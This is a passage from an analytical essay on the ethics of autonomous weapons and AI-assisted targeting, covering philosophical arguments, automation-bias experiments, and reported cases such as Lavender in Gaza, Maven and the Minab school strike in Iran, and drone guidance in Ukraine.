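They hold that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons will do so. The thought experiment shows how one could fail. With human crews, each civilian in the district runs a one in 1,000 risk of being killed. If the system halves that risk for everyone, nobody has reason to prefer the crews. But suppose that 10,000 of the civilians are herders, whose long staffs resemble rifles in the sensor data, and that the system kills 25 herders and 25 of the 90,000 townspeople. A townsperson's risk drops to one in 3,600, but a herder's rises to one in 400. The herders then have a serious complaint, even though total civilian deaths have halved. Human Rights Watch similarly warns that developers' biases could enter a weapon through its programming or training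 data.

The drug comparison is also limited because patients take the drug for their own benefit, while civilians gain nothing from being near an air strike. The system benefits them only compared with a strike by human crews, so the defence works only if the army would otherwise have sent those crews.

Overall, the responsibility gap survives the stipulation in a weak form. Sparrow himself wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument concerns machines with much more independence, and it is easier to tell who is responsible when the weapon is simple. The practical danger may instead be the one Filler (2026) identifies in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, who thinks commanders will use machines as a pretext for giving up responsibility that is still theirs. Institutions can make that harder, partly through the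 law on commanders' accountability.

### Human dignity

In an early case for a treaty, the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argued from human rights as well as from the law of war. For Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the trouble was the "dehumanization of lethal decision-making". A year later Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, took up the subject in Heyns (2013), *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, and asked for a moratorium. Put together, their position comes to this:

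1. Nobody may take a human life without some deliberation about taking it.
2. A machine cannot deliberate in the way that this requires.
3. When an autonomous weapon kills someone, no human has deliberated about that death.
4. So the killing violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim was a lawful target.

Heyns said that taking any life deserves "as a minimum some deliberation" and that war without reflection is "mechanical slaughter" (UN News, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*). But armies have always killed people whom nobody thought about, as when a gun crew fires at a map reference without considering the lives of the people in the trench. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that autonomous targeting fails to respect the enemy even in restricted settings, where the case for it is better than critics admit. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and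 Respect*, objects that any difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be targeted, but only to other human beings. If so, an artillery crew may fire at the trench and a machine may not. This separates the two cases neatly, but the soldiers in the trench might not insist on the distinction if the machine were less likely to maim them. The argument also doesn't cover the civilians in the thought experiment, who never gave up that right to anyone.

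When deciding whether to kill, a machine might take into account every fact that a careful officer would, and more. Heyns argued that machines should not have power over life and death because they "lack morality and mortality", as quoted in JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Presumably he meant that something that cannot die does not grasp what it is taking away. This objection is about the nature of the decision-maker rather than the quality of the decision, so better software will never satisfy it. But it is difficult to say which property makes these weapons objectionable, and *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that nobody has agreed on one that marks out all of them as undignified.

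The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that human deliberation is still present, because a person programs the weapon and determines which kinds of people and objects it will attack. People did the same with older weapons such as the CAPTOR, a sea mine that releases a torpedo at passing submarines. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that programming a system whose particular actions nobody can foresee is different from deciding in the moment to kill. Heller concedes that nobody can know every target in advance. In the thought experiment, the officer who deploys the system has thought hard about a policy that will kill hundreds of people, but not about any of them individually. Whether this is enough depends on whether each person is owed deliberation, as Asaro and Heyns seem to think.

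Some critics also question the concept of dignity itself. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, calls it "integrative and open", and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists him among the critics of basing the case against autonomous weapons on dignity. People can use such an open concept to support almost any complaint about war, including complaints about bombers with human crews. They can even use it to argue for autonomous weapons. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* describes the long and degrading deaths that imprecise weapons have caused, and asks whether weapons that kill at once might be an improvement.

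One way to defend the concept of dignity is to make it more specific. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), an essay adapted from testimony to a UN meeting, treats dignity as a right not to be killed arbitrarily, unaccountably or inhumanely. But the objection to unaccountable killing repeats the responsibility gap argument, and a precise machine might kill less inhumanely than an artillery shell. That leaves arbitrariness, which again raises the question of whether someone must deliberate about each death.

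Halving the number of mistakes would affect the dignity argument least, because there would still be no human judgement behind any of the killings. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* advises campaigners to lead with this argument. Objections about accuracy invite a technical fix, and they imply that there is nothing wrong with machines killing soldiers.

Yet in this case, following the argument means that 50 more civilians die. The crews also did not always give the people they killed the deliberation that the argument requires. A terrified gunner, for example, shot a man in a doorway without deliberating at all. If that death also violated the man's dignity, then dignity is a reason against both options, and it is no longer obvious which one it favours.

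### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for objections that no technical progress could remove. John Danaher set out the first of them as numbered premises in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), and their second objection continues from it:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as a set of rules.
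2. Nobody can.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, or act for moral reasons.
4. In a just war, whoever decides to kill must act for the right reasons.
5. So letting a machine decide is wrong, even if it picks the right targets.

The premise about rules has become much less plausible. Danaher pointed out at the time that a machine might infer principles from many sample cases without anyone writing them down, and AI is now usually built by learning from examples. But Purves and his co-authors had a fallback argument that moral judgement might need consciousness, practical wisdom, or something else they thought a computer could not have.

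Purves and his co-authors had a stronger argument when they doubted that anyone can write morality down as a set of rules. The philosopher John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. Other philosophers disagree, and Danaher is not certain that morality can't be codified. Purves and his co-authors answered that if their argument is correct, it applies to every future machine as well. That is true, but it gives us no reason to think the argument is correct.

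The argument depends on the claim that good motives are necessary. One objection is that soldiers fight for pay, out of loyalty to friends or because the state conscripted them, and we don't usually call a lawful shot wrong because the gunner wasn't acting for moral reasons. Purves and his co-authors respond with the example of a racist who joins the army to kill members of a group he hates, but shoots only lawful targets. Most people feel that something is wrong here. It would be worse if a government made it a policy to recruit such men, or sociopaths who feel no moral reasons at all. Purves and his co-authors think autonomous weapons would be like an army of sociopaths.

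This comparison confuses acting for a bad reason, as the racist does, with acting for no reason, as the machine does. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) uses the difference to argue that a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is preferable to real troops, who probably act for the right one but might not, and that only ideal soldiers would be better. The defenders can still say that lacking a bad motive is not the same as having a good one. But it's unclear why the good motive has to belong to whatever fires the weapon, when an officer could deploy the machine for excellent reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both this argument and Sparrow's, and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

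Danaher tested the argument on a similar case, in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks a morally wrong target 20 per cent of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors grant that this has some force. They claim only that there is always a serious reason against using such weapons, which other reasons can outweigh. They apply this even to mines. A mine able to recognise and spare a school bus would be worse in one respect than an ordinary one, since it would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, but it might well be better overall.

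So the argument still applies under the stipulation, but it is probably outweighed. Purves and his co-authors don't say how many lives would outweigh the lack of good motives, but 50 seems more than enough.

### Mercy and refusal

The law of war permits a great deal of killing that it does not require. The political theorist Michael Walzer collected stories of "naked soldiers", in which someone has an enemy in his sights and finds that he cannot fire. George Orwell, in Spain, let a man go who was running along a trench while holding up his trousers. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Autonomous Weapons and the Significance of Choosing Not to Use Force* uses these stories to argue that people should keep the choice not to kill when killing is lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, likewise object to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people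 do. As premises:

1. The law allows soldiers to kill in many cases where it would be better not to.
2. Human soldiers sometimes hold their fire in such cases, and sometimes refuse orders.
3. Machines do neither.
4. So an army that replaces soldiers with machines loses a restraint that the law does not supply.

Someone might deny that sparing a lawful target is better, because an enemy whom a soldier lets go may later kill the soldier's friends. Defenders of mercy can reply that the law makes few distinctions among enemy soldiers. It permits killing cooks and new conscripts, whose deaths will often achieve very little.

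It is unclear how often people actually show mercy. In another of Walzer's stories, Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. The freedom to spare prisoners also allows soldiers to murder them, and the crews in the thought experiment kill some civilians out of anger. The defenders' best answer is that mercy has value beyond the number of people it saves. According to the Institute, keeping the choice to show mercy stops combat from becoming a programmed application of military necessity. This may be right, but it does little for the people whom angry soldiers shoot.

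A programmer could also give a machine some mercy, for instance by instructing it not to attack anyone who is unarmed and running away. It seems possible to program refusal too. The University of Southern Denmark's *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* considers weapons that decline unlawful orders, much as a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent. It raises the objection that a person whom a machine prevents from breaking the law has not complied with it, because the choice was never theirs. This matters when judging the commander morally, but presumably matters less to the villagers the weapon would otherwise have bombed.

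A better reason to distrust programmed refusal is that a government that wants a massacre can have the software changed. It cannot reprogram 1,000 soldiers, some of whom may refuse, leak the order or miss on purpose. The thought experiment's figures come from an ordinary campaign and leave out such orders. Suppose that a government occasionally orders an atrocity that would kill 20,000 people, and that human crews would prevent it by refusing. The system saves 50 civilians in each ordinary campaign, so its advantage disappears if such orders come more often than once in 400 campaigns. But soldiers have often obeyed such orders. If refusal would prevent only one atrocity in ten, the threshold rises to one order in 40 campaigns.

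The concern about mercy towards individuals depends partly on technology, since a future machine might recognise many of the situations in which a decent person would hold fire. The concern about losing the possibility of mass refusal by soldiers grows as machines get better and more obedient. It also depends more on how much of its army a state automates than on any single weapon.

### The case for using the machine

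Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked on building ethical limits into military robots, starts from the civilians who die now. Arkin (2013), in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argued that machines might comply with the law of war more consistently than people do in the fog of war, and that there may be a moral requirement to develop them. The argument needs only two premises:

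1. An army must not wrongly kill civilians when it could achieve the same result, at reasonable cost, while killing fewer.
2. In some missions, autonomous weapons would wrongly kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would.
3. So in those missions the army must use them.

Soldiers' fear is a large part of the case for the second premise. A soldier at a checkpoint has perhaps three seconds to decide whether an approaching car holds a bomber or a family, and may die if he waits. A machine can wait, because the worst that can happen is that the army loses it. It also doesn't get tired or want revenge for dead friends. Arkin relies mainly on a US Army survey of soldiers from the Iraq war. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes the numbers of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, or saw and did not report, as "staggering". Arkin asks only that a machine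 do better than the average soldier, not that it be perfect. The survey shows that this standard is lower than people like to think, but not that any machine has met it.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states also have a duty not to expose their own soldiers to needless risk of death, psychological damage or doing wrong. An autonomous weapon would then be obligatory even if it only matched the average performance of weapons with a human in the loop, and the system in the thought experiment performs better than that.

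The case for the weapons is strongest if the army already uses them. Suppose that 50 civilians die wrongly under the current system, and the generals propose to bring back human crews out of respect for dignity, expecting 100 to die. This would be hard to explain to the people of the district. One can find the proposal troubling without thinking that morality is only about adding up lives. Simpson and Müller defend the weapons without that assumption, and if the weapons reduce the risk evenly across civilians, each civilian could object to the crews on their own behalf.

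Opponents can accept the machine's accuracy and still dispute the premise that it causes fewer deaths, because the comparison assumes the same number of strikes. An army that risks no soldiers may strike more often. At five wrongful deaths per 100 strikes, the system kills 100 civilians in 2,000 strikes, which eliminates its advantage, and 150 in 3,000. Arkin's side can reply that this is an argument against starting wars lightly, and that it also applies to body armour and remotely piloted drones. That is true, but a government deciding whether to buy the system still has to count the extra strikes.

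The duty to minimise deaths also does not necessarily require full autonomy. Asaro proposed investing in technology that improves people's own ethical decisions. For example, an army could let the machine block a human crew's shots but never start an attack by itself. If that combination wrongly killed 40 civilians, fewer than the machine would kill alone, the same duty would require keeping the human decision. Crews would have time to make that decision in many missions, though not when defending against incoming missiles.

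Arkin's proposal is more limited than his critics sometimes suggest. He calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but says that he is not in favour of lethal autonomous weapons as such, and would confine them to specialised missions and high-intensity wars between states. His argument depends more on technology than any of the four opposing arguments does. Until someone shows that a particular system kills fewer people wrongly than human soldiers do in a particular kind of mission, his argument supports research and testing but not use. If someone does show this, dignity, good motives and the possibility of refusal will still count against the system, but people who raise these objections will have to say how many lives they are worth, which they have mostly not done so far.

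### People and objects as targets

These arguments apply differently to two possible bans. One would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, for instance by recognising body heat or a face. A wider ban would also cover weapons that target objects such as tanks, radars and missiles.

The argument from dignity needs to be more specific to justify only the narrower ban, on weapons that target people. A missile has no dignity, but most military objects have people in or near them. A ship's gun in automatic mode may shoot down an aircraft with a pilot inside, and a munition that dives on a radar may kill its operators. Nobody deliberates about those deaths, so if each death requires deliberation, the argument forbids these weapons too. Yet the Strategy Bridge essay gives the defence of a ship against enemy aircraft as a case where an autonomous system might well be acceptable. A more specific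 objection is the Human Rights Watch complaint that the weapons reduce people to data points. The wrong would then be that a machine sorts people into those it will kill and those it won't. A machine that recognises an aircraft and shoots it down does not do this, even if it kills the pilot.

Someone who cares only about civilian deaths can also accept the narrower ban, at least for now, because people change status faster than military objects do. A fighter can drop his rifle, after which nobody may shoot him, and a sensor has to detect that change within a second. This reason would weaken as sensors improved.

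The responsibility gap, by contrast, applies to attacks on objects as well as people. The same question of who is to blame arises whether a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier or a farmer for a sniper. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore support the wider ban, while those who agree with Himmelreich cannot use responsibility to justify either ban.

The narrower ban would rule out much of what Arkin proposes. The specialised missions he suggests are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter such as the Korean demilitarised zone, and the targets in all of them are mostly people. In the thought experiment, the number of lives lost because of the ban depends on why the system wrongly kills fewer civilians. If the reason is that it recognises insurgents' vehicles better, the army can keep most of the benefit under the ban. If the reason is that it doesn't panic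 when a man runs towards it with something in his hand, most of the 50 lives would be lost.

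## Do people who approve machine-selected targets exercise judgement?

Every argument for leaving the decision to kill with a person assumes that the person will really make it, rather than simply approve the machine's choice. There is less evidence on how often people do this than the confident statements on both sides suggest. Psychologists have studied people who supervise machines since the 1990s, but very few of their experiments involve soldiers, and most of what is known about current wars comes from anonymous officials.

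One sign that reviewers exercise judgement is that they reject wrong proposals more often than right ones. Someone who approves everything does not do this, and neither does someone who rejects a tenth of the names at random. The approval rate is a less useful sign, because a careful reviewer would also approve most proposals from accurate software.

### Automation bias in the laboratory

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. It can lead to errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong advice, or errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject advice that deserves trust.

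The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on how people rely on automated aids in 1999. Students did a simplified flying task while watching a set of gauges, and some also had a computer that announced when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but could fail. When the computer failed to announce an event, students with the computer noticed it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, the students using it followed the instruction about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

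Professional airline pilots also acted on a false warning in a simulator study that Mosier and other colleagues published in 1998. A message reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown them.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the tail, and practised five times. They then completed ten rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation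 was right or wrong at random, and the instructions described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

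This result is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The measure counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

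The researchers measured bias in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and members of the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to members of the public.

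The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that training made the difference. Cadets differ from other students in many ways, and these cadets took the survey three years after the public did, by which time, in 2025, AI was much more familiar. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the adjustment should account for some of that.

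The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably includes many trials in which participants agreed with the AI. The paper counts advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer after the AI gave the same one would therefore count as having rejected the advice, if their trials were included. They probably were, because the paper reports 516 cadet trials, and including every easy round with AI advice would give about 524 (236 cadets × five rounds × four of the nine conditions).

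More importantly, participants in the experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's output, whereas an officer with a target list sees the machine's label first and may never form an independent view. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it could not show whether participants would miss something the AI had failed to flag, and nobody died if they were wrong. The cadets' 8 per cent is therefore probably closer to what a well-designed procedure could achieve than to what happens in a busy operations room.

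### Vincennes and Patriot

People often cite two older disasters as evidence about humans and automated weapons, but the failures were nearly opposite.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The military inquiry found that the system's recordings showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship. They expected an attack and mistook the flight for one. A human made the lethal decision, but it did not reflect the better information available on the ship.

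In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot's software had classified the first, a British Tornado with a crew of two, as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It had classified the second, a US Navy Hornet, as a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, which had accustomed the people in charge to relying on the machine.

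The Tornado case was hard for the crew because the false label also made it dangerous to hesitate. A real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar, and they might have died if they had stopped to check.

A rule telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped on the *Vincennes*, but the crew that shot down the Tornado needed to trust it less. Both crews needed a way to tell when the machine was wrong, and enough time to use it.

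### What 20 seconds of review can achieve

A made-up example shows how much depends on this ability when software proposes thousands of targets. Suppose 30,000 of the one million adults in a territory are fighters. A classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) analyses everyone's phone records and other data, and flags 90 per cent of the fighters and only 1 per cent of everyone else.

The classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the 30,000 fighters, or 27,000 people, and wrongly flags one per cent of the 970,000 civilians, or 9,700 people. About 26 per cent of the 36,700 people on the list are therefore civilians. The share is this high despite the low error rate because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to one.

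Officers then review each name for 20 seconds, which takes about 204 hours in total. Twenty officers working 12-hour days could finish within a day. Suppose they never remove a real fighter. The result depends on how many of the wrong flags they catch:

| Share of wrong flags rejected | Civilians left on the list | Share of the list who are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,700 | 74% |
| 10% | 8,730 | 76% |
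| 80% | 1,940 | 93% |

If the officers catch only one wrong flag in ten, they raise the accuracy of the list by about two percentage points. If they catch eight in ten, they take 7,760 civilians off it. If they reject half the list at random, they may look strict, but the accuracy stays at 74 per cent. In all three cases, an army could truthfully say that a human had approved every name left on the list.

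The example generously assumes that the officers keep every correct flag. More realistically, officers who reject 80 per cent of the wrong flags might also reject 20 per cent of the right ones. The list would still be about 92 per cent accurate, but it would omit another 5,400 fighters. A commander who judges the staff by the number of targets they produce would notice those missing fighters, but probably not the 7,760 civilians the officers had kept off the list.

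The accuracy of the list also depends heavily on the share of fighters in the population. If there were only 3,000 fighters among the million, the same classifier would produce 2,700 correct flags and 9,970 wrong ones, so only about 21 per cent of the people on the list would be fighters. An army that kept running the same software as the number of fighters fell would therefore get increasingly inaccurate lists.

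### Lavender in Gaza

The example resembles the best-known allegation about military AI. In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man.

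The Israeli army denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's directives.

The two accounts agree that a system called Lavender exists and that analysts used it to process information about suspected militants. They differ over whether its output amounted to a verdict on each person and over how much work the analysts did before an attack. Neither side has published records that would settle this, such as those showing how long reviewers spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

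In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were likely incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. Six officers' accounts of their own work are fairly good evidence that hurried reviews occurred, but they can't show how common such reviews were across the army. The 20-second figure is best treated as a serious allegation that the army disputes.

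If Kahn and colleagues are right, the officers who review the flags matter less, but the worry about judgement remains. If a commander in the made-up example accepts a lower level of confidence, the classifier might flag 95 per cent of fighters and 3 per cent of everyone else. The list would then hold 28,500 fighters and 29,100 civilians, so fewer than half the people on it would be fighters. Reviewers would have to catch about 65 per cent of the wrong flags to bring the share of fighters back to the original 74 per cent. Setting the threshold is also a human judgement, and it may decide more deaths than all the later reviews, but the person who sets it is not considering any particular individual.

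### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign

The US military publicly confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data in its 2026 war against Iran, Common Dreams reported in March (*Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Senior officials said that the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons for them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

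Maven makes this speed possible by letting far fewer people do the work. Before the war, a US Army corps with 20 people on Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. At 1,000 targets a day, 2,000 people on duty around the clock would have 48 hours of staff time for each target, while 20 people would have 29 minutes. The staffing for Iran may have been quite different, and planners had probably examined some of the targets long before the war. Some of the hours that Maven removes were spent on clerical work, such as copying coordinates from one system to another, but in others a person might have noticed a mistake.

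### The school in Minab

The most important test of what AI did in this campaign is a strike on its first morning, 28 February, when at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. According to Airwars, the United States had not officially admitted causing civilian harm as of June, but it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a UN fact-finding mission had concluded that a US strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

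The original error, that US records still listed the school as a military site, is fairly well documented. The school stood on land that had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard's compound, but *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that show a wall between the two by 2016. The school also had its own website. As early as March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a *Washington Post* report that the mistake probably came from an intelligence error about the target.

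The role of AI is much less certain. The most detailed account, a Bloomberg investigation from September, relied on people involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. They said that Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some staff at Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the findings at greater length. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

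Erfan's headline goes further than the evidence, since Bloomberg's sources blamed old intelligence and staff cuts as well as reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had cited sources who said the error was human. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. His view is compatible with Bloomberg's reporting, which never claimed that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

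Some reports also said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, played a role. According to The Decoder, Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Defense One (2026) described Claude as one part of the larger system. None of these reports shows that Claude proposed the school.

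People had wrongly labelled the school as a base years earlier. No published evidence shows that an AI looked at the school and made the same mistake. If Bloomberg's sources are right, software later copied the label onto a list that staff had minutes to check, a task that had taken earlier staffs hours.

The strike might have happened even without Maven. Staff working by hand from the same database would have started with the same wrong label. But with several hours, they might have looked at recent satellite images, which by 2018 showed brightly painted walls and playground markings, or searched for the school's name. They might also have missed the mistake, as others had for years. So it is unproven that AI caused the strike, but the narrower claim that reliance on AI made the mistake harder to catch is plausible and has some support from insiders. That would be an error of omission, like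 that of the students who stopped watching their gauges because a computer was supposed to do it.

One strike is not enough to judge whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026) examines an early use of Maven in Somalia and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which in fact rose. This finding counts against the promise that AI will make war more precise, but it is weak evidence that the software caused harm, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. Livingstone puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts. If that gap is typical, analysts can improve on Maven's assessments when they get the chance to look for themselves. But the figures predate the Iran campaign and probably reflect skill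 at recognising objects in images more than skill at checking an old record against a new one.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Some small attack drones in Ukraine carry terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone on its chosen target after jamming cuts the video link. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported that this software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

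Ukrainian drone makers told Livingstone that an operator always orders the strike. Manufacturers have an interest in saying so, but their answer fits the way terminal guidance works, since someone has to mark a target before the software can follow it. The operator chooses one particular vehicle after looking at it through a camera, usually for more than a few seconds. The operator therefore exercises much more judgement about an individual target than someone reviewing a name on a list of thousands.

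However, a higher hit rate does not mean that the software hit what the operator chose. A drone that switches from a burning tank to the ambulance next to it has still hit a vehicle. Measuring such errors would require comparing, over many flights, the object the operator marked with the object the drone struck. Ukrainian units could presumably do this for flights that keep their video link to the end, which would give a rough idea of how often the software switches targets.

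Claims that drones in Ukraine choose their own victims need evidence that the software searched for a new target after launch. Film of a drone completing an attack without a signal does not show this.

### What training, time and interface design can repair

The West Point results give some reason to think that training, or at least selecting the right people, helps. Training is most useful if it teaches reviewers how a particular system fails, because a general warning to be careful with AI gives them nothing specific to check. For example, a Patriot crew that knows the software sometimes misidentifies aircraft as missiles can look for that error.

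But experience with an accurate system can work against training by teaching people to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has approved 500 correct targets in a row will find it hard to question the next one. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch, so that staff see threats often enough to stay alert. An army could keep its reviewers alert in the same way by planting false entries in its exercises. It could perhaps also use them on live lists, if it had a completely reliable way of removing them before anyone fired.

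More time for each target helps, but it slows the review. If the officers in the made-up example took ten minutes over each name instead of 20 seconds, the review would take about 6,100 hours of work. The same 20 officers would need more than 25 days, and some of the intelligence would be out of date by then. An army could take the extra time only for targets near civilians, or accept a shorter list. A crew under missile attack usually has no extra time.

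Extra time also helps little if the reviewer has no new information. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on the incorrect database entry for Minab would still have concluded that the site was a base. The reviewer needed a recent image or the 2019 note, and a screen that made them easy to find.

Better interfaces can help. They could ask reviewers for their own view before showing the machine's label, which was the most favourable feature of the West Point experiment. They could also show when each piece of intelligence was last verified, so that reviewers could tell an entry untouched for ten years from one confirmed yesterday. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI,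 so adding a paragraph of reasons beside each target might make matters worse.

After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed, according to Erfan. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its own use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI for these checks is sensible because a program can compare thousands of old records with new images, which staff cannot do. But if staff trusted Maven to catch stale data before it had a function for doing so, they will trust it more now, and they may look less closely at whatever the new check misses. Central Command could test for this by planting stale records and counting how many the software and the staff catch together.

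None of these measures changes what commanders ask the system to do. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A well-trained reviewer with an excellent screen cannot make up for a confidence threshold that fills the list with civilians, or for a schedule that allows one minute per target. Kahn and colleagues add that if standing procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions high in the organisation and may not involve any bias by the operator.

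## Does the existing law of war require a human decision?

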